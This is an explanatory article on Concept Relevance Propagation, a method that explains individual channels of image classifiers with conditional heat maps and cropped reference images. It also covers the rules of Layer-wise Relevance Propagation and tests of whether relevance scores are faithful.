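# Concept Relevance Propagation: explaining parts of vision models with reference images and crops

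## Network components, example images and heat maps

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) is a technique for explaining the decisions of neural networks, mostly image classifiers. Combined with a procedure for choosing examples, it explains one internal part of a classifier by showing real photographs in which that part contributed most to the output, each cropped to the region that mattered. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* to address a weakness of heat maps, which colour the pixels of an image by their importance for the network's answer.

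One of their examples is a photograph that a bird classifier labelled "Northern Flicker", a North American woodpecker. The heat map marks the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The map alone doesn't show whether the colour or the shape of these features drove the decision, or how much they mattered compared with the feathers. For almost any bird, the maps highlight the head or upper body, but they don't show whether the network picked up on some characteristic of the eye or the beak. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar tendency. Across 200 photographs of cats and dogs, the head covered a median of 21% of the image and received a median of 51% of the importance assigned to pixels. These figures don't show whether ears, eyes or fur made the difference.

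Achtibat and colleagues then split the Flicker's heat map into the contributions of separate parts of the network. Two of the most important parts responded to dotted texture, which lay on the bird's torso; others responded to red spots, black eyes and stripes. The dots mattered most for this prediction, which is hard to guess from the full map because it is brightest at the head. The researchers explain the mismatch with a photograph of a dog, whose fur contributed more in total than its eye. The fur's contribution was spread thinly over many pixels, while the eye's was concentrated in a few, which therefore appeared bright red.

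### Channels and activation maps

The "parts" in this example are channels of a convolutional network. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines one such network. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, and its first layer has 96 filters. Each filter is a block of weights, seven by seven pixels for each colour. The network places the filter over one spot of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image.

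The result at each spot is an activation. One filter's activations, arranged by position, form a grid called an activation map, and its outputs together are a channel, so 96 filters give 96 channels. A pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, shrinks their maps to 55 by 55. The second layer applies its own filters to this stack of maps instead of to pixels, and each later layer does the same with the maps from the layer before it. After five layers, the photograph has become 256 maps of six by six. Fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every input, turn these 9,216 numbers into a score for each class.

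Later filters combine the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to more complicated things. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth.

A filter uses the same weights at every position in the image, so it detects the same pattern at each one. Achtibat and colleagues therefore treat the whole channel, rather than each neuron in its grid, as the component to explain. In a fully connected layer, where neurons have no position, each neuron is its own component. Achtibat and colleagues often call a component a "concept". It is safer to reserve that word for the meaning a person gives the component, because some channels respond to several unrelated things and several channels may share one meaning.

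A neuron's receptive field, the part of the input that can affect it, also widens with depth. A neuron in the first layer above has a receptive field of 7 by 7 pixels. For neurons near the top of a similar five-layer network, *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) gives 195 by 195 pixels, out of an image of 227 by 227. Most of that area has little effect in practice. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured this in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* by covering an image with a patch of 11 by 11 pixels at about 5,000 positions and recording how much a chosen neuron's activation changed each time. Averaged over the images that activated the neuron most, the region that made a difference was about 70 pixels wide, compared with the 195 the architecture allowed, which is roughly an eighth of the area.

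Vision transformers, the other common family of image networks, have no exact equivalent of a channel. They cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and represent each patch by a vector of several hundred numbers that every layer updates. Part of each layer applies the same weights to every patch separately. The closest equivalent of a channel is one hidden neuron in that part, taken across all the patches. With 16-pixel patches, an image 224 pixels wide gives a 14 by 14 grid of activations for that neuron. A single coordinate of the patch vectors also gives such a grid, but there is less reason to expect it to mean anything, and researchers often look for meaningful directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates. Attention lets every patch take in information from every other, so the receptive field is the entire image from the first layer on, and cropping to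 it removes nothing.

### Where and what

A heat map is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one prediction on one image. Zeiler and Fergus made theirs by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a pomeranian's face, that probability dropped sharply, and if a ball stayed in view, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball". This method requires running the network once per position. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed how to get a map from a single backward pass, by computing how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), the method that CRP extends, also works backwards from the output, but it divides the score among the neurons that produced it, layer by layer, down to the pixels. The share that a pixel or component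 receives is its relevance, which can be negative if it counts against the class.

All of these methods produce one number per pixel. Many channels may have used the same pixel, each for a different property, but the map shows only the sum of their contributions. The Flicker's eye can be bright on the map because the model used its black color, its round shape, or both.

Global explanations visualize what a component responds to across images in general, which gives some idea of what it has learned to detect. But a visualization of a "red spot" channel does not show whether that channel contributed to classifying a particular bird. Achtibat and colleagues call methods that combine local and global explanations "glocal". Their method finds the components that mattered for one prediction and then visualizes what those components respond to.

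### Synthesised pictures and dataset images

A component can be illustrated with either a generated image or real photographs. Zeiler and Fergus credit Erhan and colleagues with generating such images in 2009 by adjusting pixels step by step to increase a neuron's activation. Zeiler and Fergus objected that the procedure needs a careful starting point and that a single optimal image gives no information about invariances, the changes to an image that do not affect the neuron's activation. The optimisation also easily produces patterns that raise the activation but that people would not recognise as anything. Much later work developed constraints to keep the images natural. Achtibat and colleagues still found the results too abstract and chose photographs, citing tests in which people found real examples easier to interpret.

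The gap has since narrowed. *VITAL* (2025) synthesises an image so that its activations match the distribution of those from real image patches, which means the result depends on choosing those patches well. For a neuron inside the network, they are the patches that activate it most. The method can also weight the activations by relevance to exclude features irrelevant to the neuron.

The second way is to search a dataset for the images that activate a component most, here called Activation Maximization or ActMax (the literature also uses the name for synthesis). Zeiler and Fergus showed the top nine image patches for a channel, each beside a projection of the structure in the patch that activated the channel. The nine patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background and not to the objects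 in front.

Girshick and colleagues visualized neurons without projections. They cut about 10 million candidate regions out of images, sorted them by one neuron's activation, removed overlapping near-duplicates, and displayed the regions with the highest activations. Some neurons responded to subjects such as people or text, and others to material properties such as dot arrays or shiny reflections. Because they didn't average the regions, if a neuron responded strongly to several kinds of image, those kinds would appear side by side.

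In both cases, the people who named the pattern had also built the method. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) counts this subjectivity as a major limitation of visualisation generally, and it affects synthesised pictures just as much. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed it by showing paid online workers the 60 images that most activated a neuron, each reduced to the active region. The workers named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit. In each layer, about 60% of the neurons had a theme that covered more than three quarters of their images. That is impressive for a network whose training labels named only scenes, not objects, but many neurons lacked such a consistent theme even among their own top images.

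### The procedure in five steps

Natural photographs contain many things that have nothing to do with the component, so Achtibat and colleagues use heat maps on the example images themselves. One of their examples is channel 274 in a late layer of VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network.

1. Score the components. The network classifies an image, say as "dog", and a backward pass assigns each channel its share of the class score. Channels with a high share are the ones worth explaining, and channel 274 is one of them.
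2. Rank images. For every image in a dataset, the analyst computes how strongly the channel was activated, or how relevant it was to the output, and keeps the top few as reference images. Ranking by relevance is called Relevance Maximization, or RelMax. For channel 274 the authors show twelve images in which it was most relevant to the class "dog".
3. Crop. The position at which the channel's value peaks has a known receptive field, and the crop discards whatever lies outside it.
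4. Mask. Within the crop, a conditional heat map marks the pixels that matter through this channel alone. The analyst smooths the map and blacks out the pixels below a threshold, which in the authors' examples is 40% of the map's highest value.
5. Interpret. A person compares the pieces that remain and names what they share, in this case "fur". A conditional heat map of the original dog photograph then shows where the fur was.

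The first four steps are computations that require choosing a few settings. The fifth is a judgement, and Achtibat and colleagues admit that it often depends on the viewer. Cropping and masking do not depend on how the images were ranked, so they can also improve an ActMax display.

### What activates a component, and what the network uses it for

The choice between activation and relevance in the second step matters, as three photographs from Zeiler and Fergus illustrate. In a photograph of a car, the most strongly activated channel of the top convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, but when they slid their grey square over the picture, the class probability depended most on the wheel. In another, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, while the correct class depended on a dog. In the photograph of the pomeranian, the strongest channel responded to the same part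 of the picture that the class depended on. Three photographs cannot establish how often the two differ, but they do show that the most strongly activated channel need not be the one that matters most for the classification.

Ranking images by activation and by relevance can give different results because relevance depends on what later layers do with an activation. Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts channel B's activation from channel A's and outputs zero if the result is negative. If one image gives A a value of 5 and B a value of 6, the output is zero. If a second image gives 3 and 1, the output is 2. ActMax ranks the first image higher for both channels, although neither channel contributed anything through that neuron there. Achtibat and colleagues explain the difference with a similar two-channel case and add measurements from one layer of a ResNet, another standard convolutional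 design. Across the neurons of one channel, average activation and average relevance were barely correlated (0.11). For a single strongly activated neuron, compared across images, the correlation was 0.55. Activation therefore carries some information about relevance, at least in that layer, but is a poor substitute for it.

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) was an early attempt to account for how a network uses its channels. In the networks it studied, each channel of the last convolutional layer feeds each class score through a single weight, so the weights rank the channels for any class. The paper used this ranking to choose which channels to show, but still illustrated each one with the images that activated it most. The weights are also fixed, so unlike relevance, they cannot show that a channel mattered in one photograph of a class but not in another.

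CRP addresses two questions about a channel, what it detects and what it is for, by starting the same backward pass from different points. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies CRP to a network that takes DNA sequences as input and has an output for each cell type. To find out what a channel detects, the analysis starts from the channel's own activation, so nothing later in the network can influence the map. To find out what the channel is for, it starts from the output for one cell type and follows only the relevance that passes through the channel. Achtibat and colleagues make the same distinction for images. If relevance tracks what the network uses, which needs separate testing, what a channel is for depends on the output being explained. A channel has one list of images that activate it most, and a different list for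 each class it helps to recognise, made up of the images in which it was most relevant to that class.

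## How Concept Relevance Propagation traces one component

CRP is a small change to Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). It divides relevance among the inputs of each neuron as LRP does, but blocks relevance at every channel of a layer except the ones under study. The resulting conditional heat map therefore has both the strengths and the faults of LRP's way of dividing relevance.

### The LRP step

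Consider a neuron j. A neuron i in the layer below has activation aᵢ and connects to j with weight wᵢⱼ, so it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. The contributions from all inputs add up to zⱼ. An activation function then turns zⱼ into the neuron's output; the most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. If j has relevance Rⱼ, LRP passes to i a share in proportion to its contribution:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

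The relevance of i is the sum of the shares it receives from all the neurons it feeds. The contributions to j add up to zⱼ, so the fractions add up to one and the shares add up to Rⱼ. Each layer therefore has the same total relevance as the layer above, and the pixels' total equals the class score. This property, called conservation, also holds across activation functions because LRP passes relevance through them unchanged.

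The analyst first sets the chosen class's relevance to its score and every other class's relevance to zero. Achtibat and colleagues show why with handwritten digits. If all ten outputs start with their scores, the map still highlights strokes, but one can no longer tell from the sign of a stroke's relevance which digit the stroke supports.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is enough to follow the arithmetic. The inputs are 2 and 1. Unit A has weights 1 and 1, so its value is 2 + 1 = 3. Unit B has weights 2 and −1, so its value is 4 − 1 = 3. The output multiplies A by 2 and B by 1, which gives 6 + 3 = 9. Going backwards, A receives a relevance of 6 and B a relevance of 3, and each divides its relevance between the inputs:

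| | Relevance | Share of input 1 | Share of input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Unit B | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Both units (the full map) | 9 | 8 | 1 |

A and B have the same activation, but A has twice the relevance because the output depends more on A. The second input's relevance of 1 in the full map doesn't show that this input supported the output through A and counted against it through B.

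### Biases, cancellation and the rules for handling them

Most neurons also add a bias, a learned constant that does not depend on the image. If A had a bias of 3, its value would be 6, and half of its relevance would go to the bias instead of the inputs. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* treats each bias as an additional input with a fixed value of 1. Relevance is then conserved when the biases' share is counted, and the amount lost to them can be measured. On 200 photographs classified by VGG-16, the basic rule assigned an average of 92% of the class score to the biases. Half of the relevance in the pixel maps was negative, so positive and negative values largely cancelled, and their sum had little relation to the score.

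Dividing by a small zⱼ causes a different problem. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, so its value is 0.1, and the output multiplies this value by 10. The neuron's relevance is 1, and the basic rule assigns its inputs relevances of 50 and −49. If a slight change in the image pushes the neuron's value just below zero, ReLU turns it off and both relevances drop to zero, although the class score falls by only 1. Deleting the input that contributed 5 would also lower the score by only 1, so its relevance of 50 greatly overstates the effect of removing it.

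The optimal-transport analysis proves that such jumps are a general feature of the basic rule in ReLU networks. The size of a jump depends on the contributions that cancel at the neuron, however small the change in the image. In VGG-16, a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the basic rule's map by 1.5% and the maps from the other rules tested by 0.06% to 0.11%.

Researchers have proposed several rules for dividing relevance. The table below applies them to the neuron with contributions of 5 and −4.9 and a relevance of 1.

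| Rule | Method of division | Share of the input contributing 5 | Share of the input contributing −4.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | In proportion to the contributions | 50 | −49 | 1 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.1) | As the basic rule, but moves the denominator away from zero by ε | 25 | −24.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamma (γ = 0.25) | Multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ, then divides in proportion | 4.63 | −3.63 | 1 |
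| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = −1) | Divides α times the relevance among positive contributions and β times among negative ones | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Z-plus | In proportion to the positive contributions only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flat | Equally among all connected inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The epsilon rule absorbs part of the relevance, and the amount depends on the size of ε relative to the neuron's value. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, set ε to 0.000001 for convolutional networks. A value that small prevents division by zero but would leave the shares of 50 and −49 almost unchanged. Their training method rewards a network for placing relevance on meaningful object parts, and they expect the background to lose relevance as a result. This expectation relies on relevance being conserved, which they describe as approximate,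 and they test the effect empirically.

The gamma rule dampens cancellation by favouring positive contributions, and it approaches z-plus as γ grows. In VGG-16, the biases absorbed 16% of the score with z-plus instead of 92%. However, when the class score is positive, z-plus produces a map with no negative values, so the map cannot show evidence against the class. In the small network above, z-plus would change B's shares from (4, −1) to (3, 0) and the full map from (8, 1) to (7, 2), and the explanation would no longer show that the second input inhibits B.

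The alpha-beta rule keeps negative evidence and controls its strength, but it relies on every neuron having both positive and negative contributions. If a neuron has no negative ones, implementations usually drop the β part, and with α = 2 the neuron passes on twice the relevance it received. In the optimal-transport paper's worked example, this happens at a neuron with a relevance of 12, so the inputs receive a total of 18 for an output of 6. The paper's variant switches to z-plus at such neurons.

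The flat rule ignores both weights and activations, so its map shows only which pixels are connected to the neuron. This makes it useful for finding receptive fields.

Analysts usually combine these rules. A common combination is epsilon in the fully connected layers, z-plus or gamma in the convolutional layers and flat in the first layer. Achtibat and colleagues use different combinations in different experiments, following earlier findings that combinations give better heat maps than a single rule. A channel's relevance depends on the rules used, so two analyses are comparable only if they used the same combination.

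### Masking the other channels

CRP adds one factor to the LRP step:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · mⱼ · Rⱼ

The mask mⱼ is 1 if neuron j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. In a convolutional layer, the mask is the same at every position in a channel, so all the relevance that the chosen channel received passes through. In layers without a condition, the mask is 1 everywhere and CRP is identical to LRP. To compute a conditional heat map, the analyst runs LRP from the class output down to the layer with the condition, multiplies the relevance there by the mask, and continues to the pixels. This takes about as long as one backward pass and requires no retraining or labelled concepts.

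In the small network, keeping only A gives the map (4, 2), and keeping only B gives (4, −1). The two sum to the full map, (8, 1). Conditional maps add up this way because the fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ come from the forward pass and don't depend on which channels the mask keeps.

The maps for individual channels add up to the full map only if they cover every channel in one layer and all the relevance flows through that layer. Channels in different layers carry some of the same relevance, because relevance that passes through a late channel then passes through earlier ones. In a ResNet, shortcut connections carry activations around groups of layers, so the channels inside such a group account for only part of the class score.

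Choosing a class is also a condition, because it masks the other outputs. If an analyst selects "dog" at the output and a fur channel in a hidden layer, the resulting map shows the pixels that supported "dog" through the fur channel. Achtibat and colleagues compare conditions in different layers to a logical AND, because relevance has to pass through a chosen component in each layer. Choosing several channels in the same layer works like an OR, because relevance can pass through any of them.

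Both comparisons are approximate. The OR is a sum, so opposing contributions cancel. For the second input in the example, 2 from A and −1 from B add up to 1. The AND requires a path from one component to the other, so two channels can both be strongly active on a photograph and still yield an empty map if the earlier channel contributes nothing to the later one.

Because relevance is conserved, the sum of a conditional map measures how much the channel contributed to the class score, which is 6 out of 9 for A. In a real network, biases and the epsilon rule absorb some of the relevance before it reaches the pixels, and different channels may lose different amounts. Comparing channels by their relevance in their own layer is therefore safer than comparing the sums of their conditional maps.

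Adding up the heat map values within a region shows which channels mattered there. Achtibat and colleagues use these sums to draw a "concept atlas". They divide a photograph into small patches of similar pixels, add up each channel's conditional map within each patch, and colour the patch according to the channel with the highest sum. A pattern of dots marks the channel with the second-highest sum. For the Northern Flicker, the red-spot and black-eye channels came first at the head, as expected. The red-spot channel also came second in the tail, which drew attention to a red stripe in the feathers. In the atlas of a green lizard on a wall, one channel for grainy texture covered both the stones and the lizard's scales.

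*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* starts from a region of the image instead and calculates which hidden units carry the relevance that ends there, without a separate backward pass for each channel. The calculation requires a rule that produces no negative shares, such as z-plus. In the paper's photographs of cats and dogs, the head received a disproportionate share of the relevance. The head and body received their relevance through largely different channels, which a heat map alone would not show.

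### Starting from the class or from the component

In the small network, the backward pass can start from unit A's own activation, which is 3, or from the class output. Starting from A gives the map (2, 1). Starting from the output and passing through A gives (4, 2), which is the same map doubled.

The second map is twice the first. For a single neuron, the two maps always have the same pattern because the fractions below the neuron do not depend on anything above it. Starting from the class only multiplies the map by the ratio of the neuron's relevance to its activation, which can change the map's strength and sign. For example, if another class used A with a weight of −1, A's relevance for that class would be −3 and its map would be (−2, −1).

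A channel consists of many neurons at different positions, each with its own ratio, so starting from the channel can give a map with a different shape than starting from the class. Suppose a channel responds to dark circles and is active both at a dog's eye and at a button on its owner's coat. Both circles appear in a map that starts from the channel, but the button is fainter in a map that starts from "dog" if later layers make little use of the channel at that position. Pooling has a similar effect, because relevance returns only to the position that held the largest value in its neighbourhood. Other positions where the channel was active receive no relevance from the class, but still appear in a map that starts from the channel.

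To identify what one channel detects, Achtibat and colleagues started from that channel's own output. The photographs that activated the channel most contained a variety of things, even after cropping. The heat maps highlighted the orange and red parts, which all the photographs shared.

Starting the backward pass from a class revealed differences among four channels that responded to buttons or keys. Their activation maps were similar on a photograph of a remote control. When the pass started from "remote control", two channels for round buttons received positive relevance, while a channel for the key layout of a keyboard received negative relevance. When the pass started from "laptop" on a photograph of a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. The fourth channel, which responded to both round and angular buttons, had little relevance for either class and mattered more for typewriter keyboards.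 Activations and relevance maps that started from the channels would not have shown that the network used these channels to tell the two devices apart.

A channel can be highly relevant to a class without distinguishing that class from others. It may raise the scores of "dog", "wolf" and "fox" by similar amounts. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities in a final step, and raising every score equally leaves those probabilities unchanged. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* addresses this in its DNA model, whose outputs are cell types. It computes a channel's relevance for each cell type and subtracts the average over all of them, leaving only the differences between cell types. Someone analyzing an image model could do the same with a group of similar classes, though this would take one backward pass per class.

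The choice of rule also affects how much the map depends on the class. In the optimal-transport paper's VGG-16 tests, z-plus ranked the pixels almost identically for the most likely class and the runner-up (a rank correlation of 1.00, against 0.76 for the basic rule). This makes it doubtful that starting from a particular class always produces a map specific to that class. The maps combine all channels, so they do not show how much any single channel's relevance changed between classes.

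### What a channel is made of

The relevance that a channel passes down also shows which channels in the layer below influenced it. For each lower channel, CRP adds up the relevance it receives from the upper channel across all positions in both. If the two inputs of the small network were channels, A would pass 4 of its 6 units of relevance to the first and 2 to the second. B would pass 4 to the first and −1 to the second, because the second inhibited it.

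Repeating this layer by layer produces what Achtibat and colleagues call a concept composition graph. Their example uses a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, and starts from a channel in VGG-16's last convolutional layer that they named "animal on branch". At each step they kept the two lower channels that contributed most, drew lines with widths proportional to relevance and showed reference images for every channel. Some lower channels responded to horizontal wood or to something brown and knobby, which fits the branch, and others to colourful feathers and threads, which fits the plumage.

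Earlier methods drew such graphs from the network's weights or from typical activations, so they produced one graph for the whole model or for each class. A composition graph is specific to one photograph and one starting point. On a photograph of a squirrel, the same "animal on branch" channel might rely on fur channels instead of feather channels. The graph gives more detail about a single decision, but learning how the channel usually works requires graphs from several photographs.

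The graph also leaves a lot out. The two channels shown at each step may carry only a modest part of the relevance, and inhibiting channels, which fall at the other end of the ranking, appear only if the analyst asks for them. Every label is someone's interpretation of a set of reference images, so a wrong label on a lower channel can make a wrong account of the upper channel look well supported.

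### Attention and normalisation in transformers

The LRP step assumes that a neuron adds up inputs multiplied by fixed weights. Attention layers and normalisation layers in a transformer do not fit this assumption. In an attention layer, each image patch has a query, a key and a value, which are vectors calculated from the patch. The layer multiplies a patch's query by the keys of all patches to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to one (softmax), and uses these weights to mix the values. The weights therefore depend on the image. A normalisation layer divides each patch vector by a measure of its spread, so the divisor also depends on the image.

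AttnLRP, a 2024 extension of LRP by several of CRP's developers, adds rules for these operations. When the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, each receives half of the relevance. For example, multiplying an attention weight of 0.5 by a value of 4 gives 2, and a relevance of 2 is split into 1 for the weight and 1 for the value. The value's share shows what information the patch supplied, while the weight's share continues through the softmax to the queries and keys and shows why the network attended to that patch. A simpler approach treats attention weights as constants, so its explanations leave out how the network computed those weights.

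For the softmax, AttnLRP replaces the function with a linear approximation around the current scores. A score xᵢ with attention weight sᵢ then receives

xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · ΣR)

where Rᵢ is the relevance of that attention weight and ΣR is the total relevance of all the weights in the same softmax. The bracket is positive if the weight received more relevance than its size alone would account for. These amounts need not add up to ΣR. The difference belongs to the constant term of the approximation, which behaves like a bias, so conservation is again incomplete.

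Normalisation needs its own rule because doubling every number in a patch vector leaves the normalised vector unchanged. A linear approximation of the whole operation would therefore assign relevances that add up to zero, so the total relevance would be lost at every normalisation layer. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes relevance through the division unchanged. This preserves the total but ignores each coordinate's effect on the divisor.

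With these rules, CRP's mask works in a transformer as it does in other architectures. To study one hidden neuron, the analyst keeps its relevance at all patches and removes the relevance of the layer's other neurons. Attention then spreads the remaining relevance over the image, so the map may highlight pixels far from the patch where the neuron was active.

This matters especially for the vision transformer components that Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) study in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*. Many of these components come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses each patch's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Such a direction can be active at scattered patches that do not contain what it responds to. Kim and colleagues use AttnLRP to find the pixels that activated it. AttnLRP gives each patch one value for every coordinate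 of its vector, and they take the length of the vector these values form. This length is never negative, so it shows how strongly a patch affected the component but not whether it raised or lowered the activation.

### Recent reformulations

Conservation alone does not determine how to divide relevance, since any shares that add up to Rⱼ satisfy it. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* therefore recasts LRP as an optimisation problem. The analyst first chooses a reference, which is a target for how each neuron should divide its relevance, given as numbers from the forward pass. Of all the ways to send the class score back through the network without loss at hidden neurons, only LRP's matches the reference divisions exactly. The paper measures the mismatch by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Using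 the contributions themselves as the reference gives the basic rule, and using the positive contributions gives z-plus. Alpha-beta corresponds to a weighted mixture of the positive and negative contributions.

The theorem shows what the existing rules have in common, but not which reference is right or whether the result reflects what the network relies on. In practice, it is useful for finding new rules. One of them lets α vary from neuron to neuron, so that more active neurons send more of their relevance to the inputs that excited them. On VGG-16, this rule scored slightly below z-plus in a test that blurs image regions in order of relevance. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose hidden values can be negative, it scored highest of the rules tested, while z-plus lost part of the class score.

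A second new rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, compares the entire flow of relevance with the reference instead of comparing the division at each neuron. Suppose an input contributes 1 to each of two hidden neurons, which then contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. Ordinary LRP sends 4 through the first neuron because it divides the output's relevance using only the last layer's contributions. The Sinkhorn rule also uses the input's equal contributions to both neurons, and it sends only 10/3 through the first.

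The Sinkhorn share depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying the first neuron's activation by nine and dividing its outgoing weight by nine does not change what the network computes, but it raises the Sinkhorn share to 30/7, while z-plus still gives 4. This is a serious drawback for CRP, because a ranking of channels by relevance should not depend on the units in which the network stores its activations. The Sinkhorn method also takes a median of 22 seconds per photograph on VGG-16, compared with 0.16 seconds for z-plus.

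Kim and colleagues argue that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they trace the vector of all channel activations at one position instead of a single neuron. An input's "sharing ratio" measures how much its contribution points in the same direction as the resulting vector. In the small network, the two inputs can be treated as two positions in the image, and A and B as two channels at one position in the next layer. The vector to explain is then (3, 3), to which the first input contributes (2, 4) and the second (1, −1). The second contribution is at right angles to (3, 3), so its sharing ratio is 0 and the first input's is 1. Sharing ratios do not depend on the output weights, whereas LRP gave the inputs 8 and 1 because the output used A more than B.

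Chaining these ratios from layer to layer yields a map of the pixels that formed the vector, which Kim and colleagues call its instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF). This map corresponds to a CRP map that starts from a component's own activation, but it covers a whole vector. It cannot separate the channels within the vector, and in the example it hides the second input's opposite effects on A and B. Kim and colleagues recover individual concepts by looking for recurring directions among many such vectors, then use the iERFs to show what each direction responds to.

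Kim and colleagues criticise CRP for depending on a class score and for often requiring a predefined set of concepts. The first objection applies when the backward pass starts from a class, but not when it starts from the component. The second is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Achtibat and colleagues, who took channels directly from trained networks and named them afterwards. The more important difference is how the two methods link concepts across layers. Kim and colleagues measure how much a concept in one layer affects a concept in a later one with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients while the activations move from a baseline to their actual values. They chose it because it did best in tests that removed or restored earlier concepts and recorded the effect on later ones. CRP uses LRP's rules to calculate the links in its composition graphs, so the strength of a link,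 like the relevance of a channel, varies with the rule.

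## Do relevance scores match what the network uses?

A channel's relevance score depends on the rules used to distribute relevance, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the network uses the channel. Switching channels off tests this directly. If the scores are accurate, removing the most relevant channels should damage the prediction quickly, and removing the least relevant ones should have little effect.

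### Removing channels in order of relevance

Achtibat and colleagues tried this on VGG-16 with 250 randomly drawn images. For each image, they ranked the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by relevance, summed over all positions. They set the channels to zero one after another, most relevant first, and recorded how much of the original confidence remained. They then repeated the test with the least relevant channels first.

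| | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels needed to cover this share of the positive relevance | 58 | 74 | 100 |
| Channels removed when confidence has fallen by this much, most relevant first | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| Channels remaining when confidence has fallen by this much, least relevant first | 4 | 3 | 2 |

About 300 of the 512 channels played no part in an average prediction.

Removing 14 channels did as much damage as the relevance scores would suggest for removing 58. Inhibiting channels, which have negative relevance, can explain part of the difference. Suppose the positive relevances add up to 100 and the negative ones to −40, so the class score is 60. Removing channels with a total relevance of 51 leaves 49 − 40 = 9, which is 15% of the original score, although almost half of the positive relevance remains. The same effect helps keep the score up when channels are removed in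 the opposite order, lowest relevance first, because the inhibiting channels go first. By the time only four channels are left, no inhibiting channels remain to offset them, so this doesn't show that the intact network needs only those four.

In the first layer and a middle layer, confidence fell more slowly when the most relevant channels were removed first, and earlier when the least relevant were removed first. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that many classes share simple features such as edges and colour gradients, and that these features can partly replace one another.

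The experiments also covered a ResNet34, where shortcut connections let relevance bypass whole layers. Most layers received less than 7% of the total. One layer received about 52%, and removing its channels strongly affected confidence. Another received about 0.6%, and removing all its channels left more than 80% of the confidence. An analyst should therefore check a layer's share before studying its channels, since a channel can rank first in a layer that hardly affects the prediction.

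These results support the ranking, but the test was easy because it compared the relevance order only with its reverse. A channel that is inactive on an image has no relevance, and removing it changes nothing, so any ranking that puts inactive channels last would do fairly well. Ranking by activation would also put them last. Without a comparison with that ranking, the experiment can't show how much better relevance is than simpler scores.

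The choice of layer also helped. Only pooling and fully connected layers lie between VGG-16's last convolutional layer and the output. Achtibat and colleagues use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, and in ReLU networks this rule gives nearly the same result as multiplying each activation by its gradient. That product predicts how far the score would fall if the activation were set to zero. In the small network used earlier, unit A has a relevance of 6, and setting it to zero lowers the output from 9 to 3. The prediction is exact as long as no later ReLU switches on or off. The experiment therefore mostly tests how well this prediction holds when many channels are set to zero together, which is narrower than testing whether LRP works in general.

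Achtibat and colleagues included only predictions with a probability above 50%, to limit the variation in the results, but an analyst may be more interested in the uncertain ones. Setting channels to zero also creates internal states that did not occur in training, especially when hundreds of channels are zeroed, and some of the lost confidence may be due to these unfamiliar states. The pixel map could be wrong even if the ranking were perfect, because the ranking depends only on the layers above the channel, while the map also depends on the layers below.

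### Randomising the network

The best-known objection to heat maps comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested pixel-level maps. They reasoned that if a map explains a trained network, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. In the first test, they replaced the weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

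Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the activation maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed even when the network was largely random. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later reported a bug in the original code that had kept these maps identical when the early layers were randomized, but the corrected maps were still insensitive to the later layers.

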